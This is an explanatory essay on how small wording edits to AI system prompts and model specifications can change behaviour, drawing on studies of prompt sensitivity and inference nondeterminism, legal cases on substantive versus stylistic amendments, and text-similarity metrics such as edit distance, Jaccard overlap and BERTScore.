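# When small wording changes to an AI's instructions change its behavior

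## What makes an instruction edit cosmetic or substantive

Companies steer AI chatbots and assistants largely with written instructions in ordinary language, which they revise often. Many revisions leave the system's behavior unchanged, but others alter it, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in April 2026 a 25-word limit on what the company's coding assistant wrote between steps, combined with other prompt changes, made the assistant's code worse. In Marketplace's *Small tweaks to AI prompts can have significant impacts on output* (2025), the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor concluded that developers should test every prompt change before releasing it.

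Few teams thoroughly test their instruction edits. Practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) mostly made a small change, looked at a handful of outputs and relied on intuition. One could arrange proper human review only about once a month. It would help to know in advance which edits need thorough review, but that requires some agreement on what makes an edit harmless, which isn't obvious.

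### Two texts that act in different ways

A *system prompt* is the standing set of instructions a deployed model receives before the user's first message. It typically sets the assistant's name and role, the tools it may use, the format of its answers and the requests it should refuse. For *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 vendors. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. By a rough automatic count, 58% of the words in the collection dealt with tools and procedures and only about 5% with safety policy, so most of the text a prompt editor works on is operational.

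The model reads this text at run time. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the web, desktop and mobile apps for Claude, the company's model, start every conversation with a system prompt, which the company updates periodically. An edit therefore takes effect in the next conversation, and the company can undo it just as quickly. The edit affects only the products that use that prompt, so Anthropic's updates do not apply to the Claude API, which outside developers use to build on the same model.

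Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed per release across 12 dated releases of the official Claude Sonnet prompt, which now runs to about 3,000 words. They leave open whether these edits changed how the model behaves.

A *constitution* is a document that states how a model should behave and that developers use to train or judge it. It affects behavior indirectly. Anthropic, which published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, has Claude use the document to produce training material: conversations in which the constitution is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. A sentence in the constitution thus shapes many examples and rankings, and training later versions of Claude on them adjusts the internal parameters that determine how those versions behave. Editing the sentence doesn't change a model already in service,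 and any effect comes only when the company trains the next one.

OpenAI's document of this kind is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read. The company usually aims to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of the present, so training may lag behind the text. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. The new version also drops most of the style rules and calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). But OpenAI also said that its current models did not fully reflect the new text and that it was still exploring training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*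 (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Comparing OpenAI's models the day before and the day after the announcement would therefore have revealed very little about the edit.

### Same words, same meaning, same behavior

Someone who says that a revision "changes nothing" may be talking about the words, their meaning to a human reader, or the model's behavior. Software can compare the words, but a person has to judge the meaning, and no one can tell from the text alone whether the model will behave differently.

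Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, went through a line-by-line comparison of the new Model Spec and its predecessor. He found many rewordings and relocated passages but judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. This is one reader's judgment about meaning, and he also lists changes that he thinks are important.

An edit can change an instruction's meaning without changing the model's behavior. In the user study in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, 16 participants each spent up to ten minutes rewriting a comment moderator's system prompt to enforce the policy they wanted. The researchers then ran the original and rewritten prompts on the same 20 real comments. With an ordinary prompt editor, participants' rewrites changed the model's verdict on an average of 3.25 of the 20 comments, and four of the 16 participants changed no verdicts.

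A model can weigh a word differently than people do. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words such as "must" or "should" to everyday sentences that express no duty, and asked both people and models to rate how strongly each sentence expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5. People's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The added word almost alone determined the model's rating, while people also relied on other clues. The study tested judgments about sentences rather than obedience to instructions, and its models are now old, so its figures should not be applied to current assistants.

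| Comparison | Same words? | Same meaning to a reader? | Same behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, moved unchanged to a different model | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Model Spec before and after October 2026 | No | Largely, in Mowshowitz's view | Depends on later training |
| Moderation prompts of the four participants | No | No | Yes, on 20 comments |
| Everyday sentence with and without a word like "should" | Nearly | Somewhat different | No, for GPT-4o |

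### A definition that looks only at behavior

A *cosmetic edit* changes the model's behavior on the inputs that matter by no more than a stated tolerance, and a *substantive edit* changes it by more. The definitions are based on behavior because people who depend on an assistant care about what it does.

Suppose a parcel company runs a support assistant, and its system prompt contains this line: "You may share the customer's address with the courier." Write *p* for the old prompt, *p′* for the edited one and *x* for an input, such as a message from a courier who cannot find the house. Let *r(p, x)* be the share of runs in which the assistant gives out the address. The effect of the edit on that input is

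|*r(p′, x)* − *r(p, x)*|

and the edit is cosmetic if this number stays at or below the tolerance for every input in the chosen set. "Every" matters here. If an edit leaves 990 kinds of request alone and completely reverses the answer to the other ten, its average effect is only 1%, and a company that looked at the average alone could wave it through.

Whether an edit is cosmetic depends equally on the model and the inputs. Anthropic says that "each model behaves slightly differently" and that it retunes its coding product before each release, so an edit that was cosmetic on one model may not be on its successor. As for inputs, rewording the courier line is unlikely to affect the answer to a question about refunds. In the moderation study, only eight of the 20 comments were borderline, and the four participants who changed nothing might have changed something on a harder set.

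An edit's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. If another line forbids sharing personal data with anyone, the sentence about couriers may be the only thing that permits disclosure, or the model may already be ignoring it. Potential conflicts between instructions are common. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of 407 files contained both a call for brevity and a call for thoroughness. They caution that the two can apply to different situations, but where they conflict, a small change to one could change which one the model follows.

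Whether an edit counts as cosmetic also depends on what the tester measures. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes prompts that changed which evidence a model selected for a claim without improving its final verdict. That change could look cosmetic to a tester who tracked only accuracy, but not to one who cared about the evidence. Testers also have to choose how much change to tolerate, and there is no natural threshold. A change of one percentage point in how often an assistant opens with a greeting is trivial, but the same change in how often it gives a stranger someone's home address may be unacceptable. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineers, lists deciding which variation to accept among the field's unsolved problems.

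Programmers have an older version of this idea that is easier to apply. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) asks a model to judge whether a code change alters the externally observable behavior of existing code, and tells the model that changes to comments and formatting do not. This is a reasonable shortcut for ordinary code, because the machine discards comments and most layout before it runs the program. But a language model receives bullets, capital letters and line breaks as input along with the words, so no type of prompt edit is guaranteed to be harmless.

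The definition leaves out the intent behind an edit. A copy editor who fixes the grammar may make a substantive edit without knowing it. The four participants in the moderation study were trying to make substantive edits, but theirs were cosmetic, at least on those 20 comments. Even the people who did change the model's behavior often failed to get the behavior they wanted. Participants labeled the 20 comments by their own standards, and the researchers scored how well the model's verdicts matched those labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Prompts from the ordinary editor averaged 0.56. Intent helps determine whether a change in behavior is a success or an accident, but it is weak evidence that a change occurred.

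### Why one changed answer proves nothing

Comparing a model's behavior before and after an edit is difficult in practice because its output can vary even when the prompt stays the same. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge at any point. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which should produce the same answer each time.

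Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions inside the model. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. The lab's test, as *GYROval* (2026) recounts it, produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0. Once the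 engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

How much variation to expect depends on the model and the task. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at temperature 0 and found a distinct output in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model. Slight changes to the input raised those figures to 57% and 27%. A good part of the variation after rewording was therefore there already, which someone who saw only the second pair of figures would miss. Both models are small and dated, but reasoning models may vary more. They write out long chains of thought before answering, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that a tiny early difference can grow along the chain until the final answer changes.

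An assistant can refuse the same request in many different phrasings, so a change in its wording is not always a change in its behavior. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on one task and got a success rate close to 96% each time, even though the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the 43 requirements. But some variation changes the substance of the response. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and repeated each request word for word. For 72% of the model-prompt pairs, the repeated lists did not fully agree, most often on the number and kind of items.

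*M-GATE* (2026) notes that at temperature 0, noise in a model's answers is limited to the few items on which the model is almost evenly split between two options. One would expect a small edit to affect those same items, so its effect is hard to distinguish from the noise.

Comparing one run of each prompt can mislead the parcel company in both directions. Say the assistant gives a courier the address in 90% of runs under the old prompt. If an edit has no effect, one run of each version will still disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the edit cuts the rate to 60%, the two runs will still agree 58% of the time, and the tester will more often than not conclude that nothing happened. Telling these cases apart requires comparing rates over many runs.

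### Four edits to one sentence

The parcel company's line can serve as a test case. An editor proposes four alternative changes to it:

- **Base line:** "You may share the customer's address with the courier."
- **Edit A** puts a bullet point in front of the sentence and leaves the words alone.
- **Edit B** inserts one word: "You may not share the customer's address with the courier."
- **Edit C** rewrites the sentence: "The courier can be given the customer's address."
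- **Edit D** replaces one word: "You should share the customer's address with the courier."

C changes far more text than the other three edits, but a human reader would not sort them by size. B turns a permission into a ban, while C seems to say what the base line said, although it no longer mentions who gives the address. D is harder to classify because its effect depends on what the assistant already did. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) describes verbs such as "may" and "should" as letting a writer calibrate what is required, recommended, expected or simply permitted, and D moves the line from permission to something nearer a recommendation. An assistant that already gave the address to every courier who asked might do nothing new under D, but one that used to check with the customer first might stop checking.

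Which of the four are cosmetic?

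## How law tells a change of substance from a change of form

Judges and legal drafters have long had to sort edits like the four to the courier line. When a legislature rewrites a statute, they have to decide whether the new words changed anyone's rights or only reworded the old rule. American lawyers call the first kind of change *substantive* and the second *stylistic* or *clarifying*, depending on the setting. They have several ways of telling the two apart, and some of their mistakes involved a single word.

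### Two opposite presumptions

When a legislature amends a law, judges presume that it meant to change something, but when it recodifies the law (reorganizes and re-enacts existing statutes in tidier form), they presume that it meant no change.

The presumption about amendments helped decide the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stone v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1995). Marvin Stone, a Canadian businessman, had 90 days to ask a court to review his deportation order, which became final on July 26, 1991. He first asked the immigration appeals board to reconsider, and went to court only after it refused in February 1993. For most federal agencies, the deadline doesn't run while a request to reconsider is pending, so under the ordinary rule he was in time. But in 1990 Congress had added a sentence to the immigration statute that required courts to consolidate any review of a request to reconsider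 with the review of the deportation order.

Although that sentence doesn't mention deadlines, six of the nine justices concluded that it had changed one. A court can consolidate two cases only if two exist. If a request to reconsider put the original order on hold, there would normally be just one case, brought at the end. So the order must remain final while the board reconsiders, the 90 days must keep running, and Stone filed too late. Congress would have had no reason to add the sentence if it had wanted the ordinary rule, and the Court wrote that when Congress amends a statute, "we presume it intends its amendment to have real and substantial effect."

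The three dissenters read the edit more narrowly, as covering people who go to court first and then ask the board to reconsider. The majority replied that such cases are very rare. It also had evidence that Congress had taken four further steps against delay at the same time, including cutting the filing period from 180 days to 90. The presumption was one of several arguments that helped lead the Court to the reading that gave the edit more effect.

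In 1957 the Court presumed the reverse. In 1948 Congress had re-enacted the Judicial Code, the law that organizes the federal courts. Under the old text, a patent owner could sue a company in the district of which it was "an inhabitant", or in one where it had both infringed the patent and kept a regular place of business. The new text changed the first option to the district "where the defendant resides". Another section of the new code counted a corporation as resident wherever it was "doing business". Transmirra Products sued Fourco Glass, a West Virginia company, in New York, where Fourco had a place of business but no one had shown that it had infringed the patent. Together, the two sections seemed to make Fourco a resident of New York. Two federal appeals courts read them that way, and three did not.

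In *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957), Justice Whittaker compared the old text with the new and then read the revisers' notes, which explained every change. The revisers had replaced "inhabitant" with "resides" because they considered the words synonyms in this context, and had dropped "whether a person, partnership, or corporation" as unnecessary. The chief reviser had written that "mere changes of phraseology indicate no intent to work a change of meaning". Since no one had clearly expressed a wish to change the law, the Court held that it had not changed. Justice Harlan dissented, partly because he thought the notes were unclear and the Court relied on them too readily.

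The size of the edit didn't matter much in either case. Adding one sentence about consolidating cases changed a deadline, but rewriting the whole code didn't change the patent rule. The judges based their presumption on the kind of bill Congress had passed.

A legal presumption can also become true because a court applies it. Before the *Fourco* decision, appeals courts disagreed about whether "resides" had changed the law. The Supreme Court held that it had not, and that ruling made it so, because the Court has the final say on what a federal statute does.

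### When the drafter calls it a clarification

A drafter can label an edit to try to settle whether it changes substance or only form. The US Sentencing Commission publishes guidelines that federal judges consult when they calculate a sentence, and it amends them often. Under section 1B1.11(b)(2), which the Fifth Circuit discussed in *United States v. Solis* (2012), a judge applying an earlier edition must consider later amendments "to the extent that such amendments are clarifying rather than substantive changes". A clarifying amendment is supposed only to spell out what the guideline already meant.

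Amendment 794, which took effect on November 1, 2015, shows how courts apply this distinction. One sentencing guideline lowers the offense level of people who played a small part in a crime, by two levels for a minor participant and four for a minimal one. Before the amendment, some courts compared the defendant only with the other participants in the same crime, while others also considered a typical offender. Under the amendment, judges compare the defendant only with the other participants.

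The Ninth Circuit treated this amendment as a clarification. The court asks whether the Commission has listed an amendment as retroactive, whether the Commission presented it as a clarification, and whether it resolves a disagreement between courts. The Sixth Circuit considered the same amendment in an opinion published on FindLaw, about a defendant who had one sentencing hearing before the amendment took effect and one after. It noted that the Commission had revised only the commentary, not the guideline's text.

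Courts generally give the Commission's label weight but don't treat it as binding. That seems right, because if the label were binding, the Commission could apply any change to old cases by calling it a clarification.

The Ninth Circuit's last question, whether an amendment resolves a disagreement between courts, is an odd one, because ending a disagreement must change the results in some of those courts. The Ninth Circuit already compared defendants with their accomplices, so for its judges Amendment 794 mostly confirmed existing practice. For a judge who had been comparing defendants with the typical offender, it could take two levels off a sentence. Similarly, the same prompt edit can change one model's behavior and have little effect on another's.

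So a legal clarification can change what an assistant does. Suppose the courier line were ambiguous, and the parcel company's assistant gave out the address in half of its runs. An editor rewrites the line so that it can only be read as a permission, and the rate rises to 95%. A lawyer could fairly call that a clarification, even though the assistant now gives out more customers' addresses.

### Word counts and effects in California

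California distinguishes between amending its constitution and revising it. Voters can amend it by initiative, where supporters collect signatures to put a proposal on the ballot and a simple majority passes it, but they cannot revise it that way. A revision must be proposed by two-thirds of each house of the legislature or by a constitutional convention, and then approved by the voters. Opponents of an initiative therefore sometimes argue that it is a revision.

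The California Supreme Court's *Strauss v. Horton* (2009) reviews at length how judges have handled that argument. Their test considers how much of the constitution's text a measure changes (the quantitative part) and how far it alters the state's basic plan of government (the qualitative part). A large enough change on either count makes the measure a revision.

In *McFadden v. Jordan* (1948), the court kept an initiative off the ballot in large part because of its length. It would have added more than 21,000 words to a constitution of about 55,000, on subjects that included pensions, gambling, margarine and surface mining. Thirty years later, in the *Amador Valley* case, the court upheld Proposition 13, which overhauled property taxes in about 400 words. But the court warned that even a simple measure could be a revision, such as one that gave all judicial power to the legislature.

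*Raven v. Deukmejian* (1990) was close to that example. Proposition 115, a package of criminal justice measures, contained two sentences that listed a dozen rights of defendants and barred California's courts from reading the state constitution as giving defendants more protection than the federal one. The proposition deleted no existing words and affected only one article, so the court found nothing unusual in its quantitative effect. But it called the qualitative effect "devastating", because the power to interpret California's constitution on those rights would in practice pass to the US Supreme Court. The California court struck down the two sentences and left the rest of the proposition in force.

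*Strauss* concerned Proposition 8, which voters passed in November 2008. It added 14 words: "Only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized in California." Earlier that year the same court had held that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry, and an estimated 18,000 couples had done so. The court nevertheless upheld the measure as an amendment, because it left the structure of government and the powers of each branch unchanged. The court said that a measure's importance did not affect the question. California had also given women the vote and restored the death penalty by amendment. Two justices wrote separately that this focus on government structure was too narrow.

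| Case | Text added | What the text did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McFadden* (1948) | More than 21,000 words | Covered pensions, gambling, mining and much else | Revision |
| *Amador Valley* (1978) | About 400 words | Limited property and other taxes | Amendment |
| *Raven* (1990) | About 170 words | Tied defendants' state rights to federal law | Revision |
| *Strauss* (2009) | 14 words | Reserved the name "marriage" for opposite-sex couples | Amendment |

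Length is a poor guide here. Proposition 8's 14 words changed who could marry, and *Strauss* did not find that they changed little. By the behavioral definition, Proposition 8 was a substantive edit, and so was everything else in the table. California's test sorts substantive changes by how deep they go, to decide which procedure they need.

A company could borrow it for that purpose. The nearest thing to *Raven* in a system prompt might be a short line such as "If these instructions conflict with the user's, follow the user's." That line deletes nothing, but it lets the user override every other line, so it deserves more review than a longer passage about refunds.

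Justice Liu (2024), in *Legislature of the State of California v. Weber*, explained that the quantitative part of the test has mattered less since 1948, when California began limiting each initiative to a single subject. The initiative in that case would have required voters to approve every new state tax, among other changes. The court ruled it a revision and ordered it off the ballot. The court considered the initiative's provisions together, reasoning that several changes can alter the plan of government in combination even if none would do so alone. A team that approves prompt edits one at a time can miss a similar combined effect.

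In November 2024 Californians voted on whether to replace the 14 words. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 3* (2024) told voters that neither result would change who could marry, because federal courts had already ruled that same-sex couples could. The measure passed with 62.6% of the vote, according to the California Secretary of State's *Official Declaration of the Vote Results on State Ballot Measures* (2024).

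Adding the sentence had changed people's lives, but removing it 16 years later had no immediate effect. The removal would have mattered if the federal courts had changed their position. Similarly, deleting a redundant line from a prompt is harmless only as long as the line that makes it redundant stays in place.

### A committee that tried to change nothing

Judges usually consider an edit after someone has made it, but drafters who want to reword a law without changing its effect need a test they can apply beforehand. The committee that restyled the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what judges and juries may hear in federal court, wrote such a test. The restyled version took effect in December 2011 and put all the rules into plainer English. The committee intended that the new wording would not change any ruling on evidence.

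In its official note to Rule 101, which U.S. Courts publishes, the committee counted a change as substantive if it met any of four conditions:

- Under existing practice in any circuit (a region with its own federal appeals court), it could lead to a different result on whether a court admits a piece of evidence.
- Under existing practice in any circuit, it could change the procedure for deciding, such as when a lawyer must object or whether the court must hold a hearing.
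- It would restructure a rule in a way that altered how courts and lawyers think and argue about admitting evidence.
- It would alter a "sacred phrase", one so familiar that changing it would disrupt practice. "Unfair prejudice" is an example.

The first condition is strict because of the words "could" and "any". An objector only had to show that a ruling could come out differently in one circuit, not that it would, or that results might change in most courts. This is close to the requirement that a cosmetic prompt edit stay within tolerance on every input, rather than on average. The last two conditions go further and protect readers' habits even where every ruling would stay the same.

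Many changes still passed. The committee broke long paragraphs into indented lists. It stopped alternating between "accused" and "defendant", because judges presume that different words have different meanings. It cut emphatic phrases such as "in all cases", because they might suggest that rules without them had exceptions.

It also removed the word "shall", which can mean "must", "may" or something else depending on context. The committee chose a replacement for each rule separately. Rules 102 and 104, for example, had both used "shall". Under Rule 104 the court now "must" decide preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified, while under Rule 102 judges "should" read the rules so as to administer every proceeding fairly.

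Committee members did not always agree on whether a change was stylistic or substantive. Joseph Kimble, the law professor who drafted the restyled rules, recalls in *Redrafting the Federal Court Rules* (2025) that if a change was purely stylistic, the restyled wording prevailed whether or not members liked it. But if even a small minority thought a change was substantive, their view usually prevailed. The committee's protocol, in a report on the U.S. Courts website, required "a significant minority". Either way, fewer than half of the members could block an edit. The committee also took public comments on the drafts until February 2010, according to another U.S. Courts report.

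Letting a minority block a new wording makes sense when the question is whether it changes the rule. If three out of ten experienced lawyers read the new sentence as changing the rule, some judge will probably read it that way too, even if the other seven lawyers disagree. The drawback is that some clumsy old wording stays when it could safely have been replaced.

### From "shall" to "should" and back

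The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure had undergone the same kind of rewrite a few years earlier, and the new text took effect in December 2007. The drafters reviewed every word and punctuation mark repeatedly. When they spotted an improvement in substance, they set it aside for a separate proposal, partly so that no one would suspect them of hiding such changes among changes of style. One change of substance still seems to have slipped through, and enough people thought so that the rulemakers reversed it.

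Rule 56 covers summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Under the old text, judgment "shall be rendered" in that situation. The restyling project did not allow "shall", so the drafters replaced it with "should".

The law was unsettled on whether a judge who finds no factual dispute has to grant summary judgment. In *Kennedy v. Silas Mason Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court had indicated that a judge could sometimes decline and hold a trial, but in *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* (1986) it had described the rule as a mandate. The 2007 drafters believed that "should" matched existing law, and *Kennedy* supported them. "Must" would have matched *Celotex*, while "shall" was vague enough to be compatible with both cases.

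When the committee later proposed a broader rewrite of Rule 56, the comments it received persuaded it that neither replacement was suitable, and the rule has again used "shall" since December 2010. The committee restored the word because the new one might change the standard, and it did not wait for a count of cases that had come out differently.

Courts had been relying on the ambiguity of "shall," which the drafters had treated as a defect in style. Any clearer word forced a choice that no one had authorized the drafters to make. Tidying a prompt can cause the same problem, because a vague instruction may leave a decision to the model that a more precise one would take away. Edit D, which turns "may" into "should" in the courier line, is the same sort of change as the one in Rule 56, and a committee that remembered Rule 56 would not approve it without scrutiny.

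### A missing comma in Maine

Punctuation can change a law's meaning as much as a verb can. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), delivery drivers sued a dairy for overtime pay. Maine's overtime law made an exception for the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution" of perishable foods and certain other products. The drivers distributed food but did not pack it, so the exception denied them overtime only if "distribution" was a separate item in the list, rather than one of the purposes of packing. A comma after "shipment" would have made clear that it was a separate item.

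The dairy argued that the missing comma meant little, because Maine's drafting manual discouraged a comma before the last item in a list. It added that on the drivers' reading the list had no "or" before its final item. The drivers replied that every other activity in the list ended in "-ing", which suggested that "distribution" belonged with "shipment" as a purpose of packing. The First Circuit found the text ambiguous and ruled for the drivers, following Maine's policy of reading wage laws in favor of workers. The dairy settled for $5 million the following year.

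The legislature soon redrafted the list, separating the items with semicolons and changing "distribution" to "distributing". This removed both the argument from punctuation and the argument from grammar. The redraft was only a clarification if compared with what the dairy thought the legislature had always meant, but compared with what the court had just held, it took away the drivers' right to overtime. An edit to a prompt has to be compared with how the model behaved under the old text, whatever the editor had meant by that text.

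### What a court sees and a model does not

The drafters' methods transfer to prompts fairly well. In the different-result test, "any circuit" becomes any model that will receive the prompt and any kind of request that matters. The minority rule becomes an easy way to find test cases. If one reviewer can describe a request that a model might answer differently under the old and new wording, the team should try that request. Keeping style edits separate from edits meant to change behavior also helps, because if a release mixes the two and the assistant starts misbehaving, no one will know which edit caused it.

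A reviewer applying these methods to the courier line would immediately reject edit B, the ban, and probably D. The reviewer could also object that C leaves out who gives the address. Edit A, the bullet point, would pass because the evidence committee thought new layout helped the reader. That verdict is the least safe to apply to AI instructions, because layout is part of a model's input.

The two presumptions don't transfer to a model, because it usually has only the new text of its instructions. In *Fourco*, Whittaker also had the old text, the revisers' notes and statements from people who had worked on the revision. A model can't infer that "resides" means the same as "inhabitant" if nothing it sees shows that the earlier text said "inhabitant". A comment in the company's change log that an edit is "for clarity only" doesn't affect the model either, because the model doesn't see the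 log.

The difference between how a judge and a model read a change is clearest when a line is deleted. If a company removes the line "Do not discuss competitors' prices", a judge who knew the history would take the removal as permission. The model receives a prompt that doesn't mention competitors, so it falls back on its training. A developer can supply some of the missing history by explaining the change in the prompt, and a model may have seen an earlier published version during training. Researchers have also applied legal methods of interpretation to the rules in AI constitutions, but a method for reading the current text does not supply its history.

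Courts also have the authority to decide whether a revision changes the law, so the Supreme Court could make the 1948 revision stylistic by holding that it was. A company has no such authority over a model, whose behavior may change even if the company calls its edit stylistic.

The parcel company, however, can test what an edit does, while judges have to work out its effect largely by reading. California's court will find a revision only if the effect must "necessarily or inevitably appear from the face" of the measure, and in 1982 it dismissed forecasts of chaos in the courts and schools as conjecture. It had no way to compare how the state would run under each version. Nor could the rules committee try "should" on a thousand old summary judgment motions before adopting it. The company can send the same thousand courier messages to its assistant under both prompts and count how often it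 gives out the address.

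## Measuring how far two texts differ

The parcel company could skip the thousand courier messages if software could tell from the two prompts alone that an edit was harmless. A *text-similarity metric* is a score of how alike two texts are, which a program computes without running the model the texts instruct. The simplest metrics count changed words, and others use a second language model to judge what changed. These metrics are fast and need little computing power. The courier line is short enough to score by hand with the simpler ones.

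### Counting words

*Word-level edit distance* is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A program finds it by filling in a grid. If *d(i, j)* is the distance between the first *i* words of the old text and the first *j* words of the new one, then

*d(i, j)* = min[ *d(i−1, j)* + 1, *d(i, j−1)* + 1, *d(i−1, j−1)* + *c* ]

where *c* is 0 if the two words at that point match and 1 if they don't. The three options stand for deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The last cell of the grid holds the answer. Edit B, which inserts "not", has a distance of 1 from the base line, and so does edit D, which replaces "may" with "should". Edit C, the rewritten sentence, has a distance of 8. The bullet point in edit A isn't a word, so its distance is 0.

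The "diff" tools that highlight changes between two versions of a document work in much the same way. They keep the longest sequence of words that both versions share and mark everything else as deleted or inserted. This locates the changed words exactly, but it doesn't show how the old words correspond to the new ones. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) describes an edit that turns "went on to conduct" into "performed". A person would say the editor cut "went on to" and swapped one verb for another, while the diff marks the whole phrase as deleted.

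*Jaccard overlap* ignores order and compares the sets of words in the two texts:

*J(A, B)* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Word overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The base line has nine words, eight of them distinct, because "the" appears twice. Edit B keeps all eight and adds "not", so its overlap is 8/9. Edit C shares only "the", "courier", "customer's" and "address", out of 11 distinct words, so its overlap is 4/11.

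The units can also be sequences of words. With sequences of five, inserting a single word breaks every sequence that spans that point. This makes the measure better at detecting copied passages, but it also makes reworded texts score as much more different.

*TF-IDF cosine* gives some words more weight than others. It multiplies the number of times a word appears in a text by a weight that is high for rare words:

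idf(*w*) = log(*M* / *m*)

where *M* is the number of documents in some reference collection and *m* is the number that contain the word. Each text becomes a list of weighted counts, and the similarity of two lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine is 1 when the two texts' word counts are proportional and 0 when the texts have no words in common. The table gives the cosine for plain word counts, with every word weighted equally.

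| Edit | Words to change | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, five-word sequences | Cosine of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bullet point added | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: "may not share" | 1 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| C: sentence rewritten | 8 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| D: "should share" | 1 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

On every measure, the ban (B) is closer to the base line than the paraphrase (C) is, so any cutoff that flagged B would also flag C. A paraphrase can be even further from the original than C is, sharing no words with it at all. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the pair "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which has a Jaccard overlap of zero.

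The rarity weights make the problem worse. Suppose the company takes its weights from 1,000 system prompts, of which 10 contain the word "courier" and 990 contain "not". "Courier" gets a weight of 4.6 and "not" gets 0.01, so adding "not" barely changes the score. Words such as "not", "may" and "only" are common because instructions depend on them, but TF-IDF treats common words as uninformative.

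Length has a similar effect. A 3,000-word prompt almost certainly contains "not" already, so inserting another leaves the single-word Jaccard overlap at exactly 1.0. With five-word sequences, the overlap would fall only to about 0.997.

Single-word Jaccard and TF-IDF also ignore word order, so they give a perfect score to "Believe the customer over the courier" and "Believe the courier over the customer". For *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built 108,463 sentence pairs with nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, on question pairs from the website Quora to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. It was right on over 90% of ordinary Quora pairs, but on only 33% of the new pairs from the same source.

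Much of this is due to the training data. In the Quora collection, 80% of the pairs with identical words meant the same thing, so a model could do well by assuming that all such pairs did. When the researchers added about 12,000 of their own pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on such pairs rose to 85%. A model that only counted words failed to learn from the same examples because it had no information about word order.

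### Comparing vectors

Later metrics try to recognize when different words mean the same thing. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why this is needed. Two older machine translation metrics rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word (strictly, each token) into a *vector*, a list of numbers that reflects both the word and its context. It then matches every word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the results. For an old text *x* and a new text *y*, with vectors scaled to length 1,

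*R* = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

*P* = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ)

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*R* is high if every old word has a close match in the new text, *P* is high if every new word has a close match in the old one, and *F* combines them.

Edit C should gain from this, because "can" can match "may" and "given" can match "share". But edit B still scores high, because each of the nine old words has an exact counterpart in it, and averaging over all the words reduces the effect of "not", the one word that matters. If we ignore small shifts in context and suppose that the best match for "not" scores 0.5, then *P* is 0.95, *R* is 1 and *F* is about 0.97.

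The raw scores also bunch together near the top of the scale, so Zhang, Kishore and colleagues rescale them against the average for a million random sentence pairs. This makes the numbers easier to read but leaves the ranking unchanged.

They also tested BERTScore on the Quora part of PAWS, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore fell from 0.76 on ordinary Quora questions to 0.69 on the word-swapped pairs, while BLEU, a common metric that counts shared word sequences, fell from 0.71 to 0.53. So the vectors helped with word order, but BERTScore still ranked almost a third of the word-swapped comparisons wrongly.

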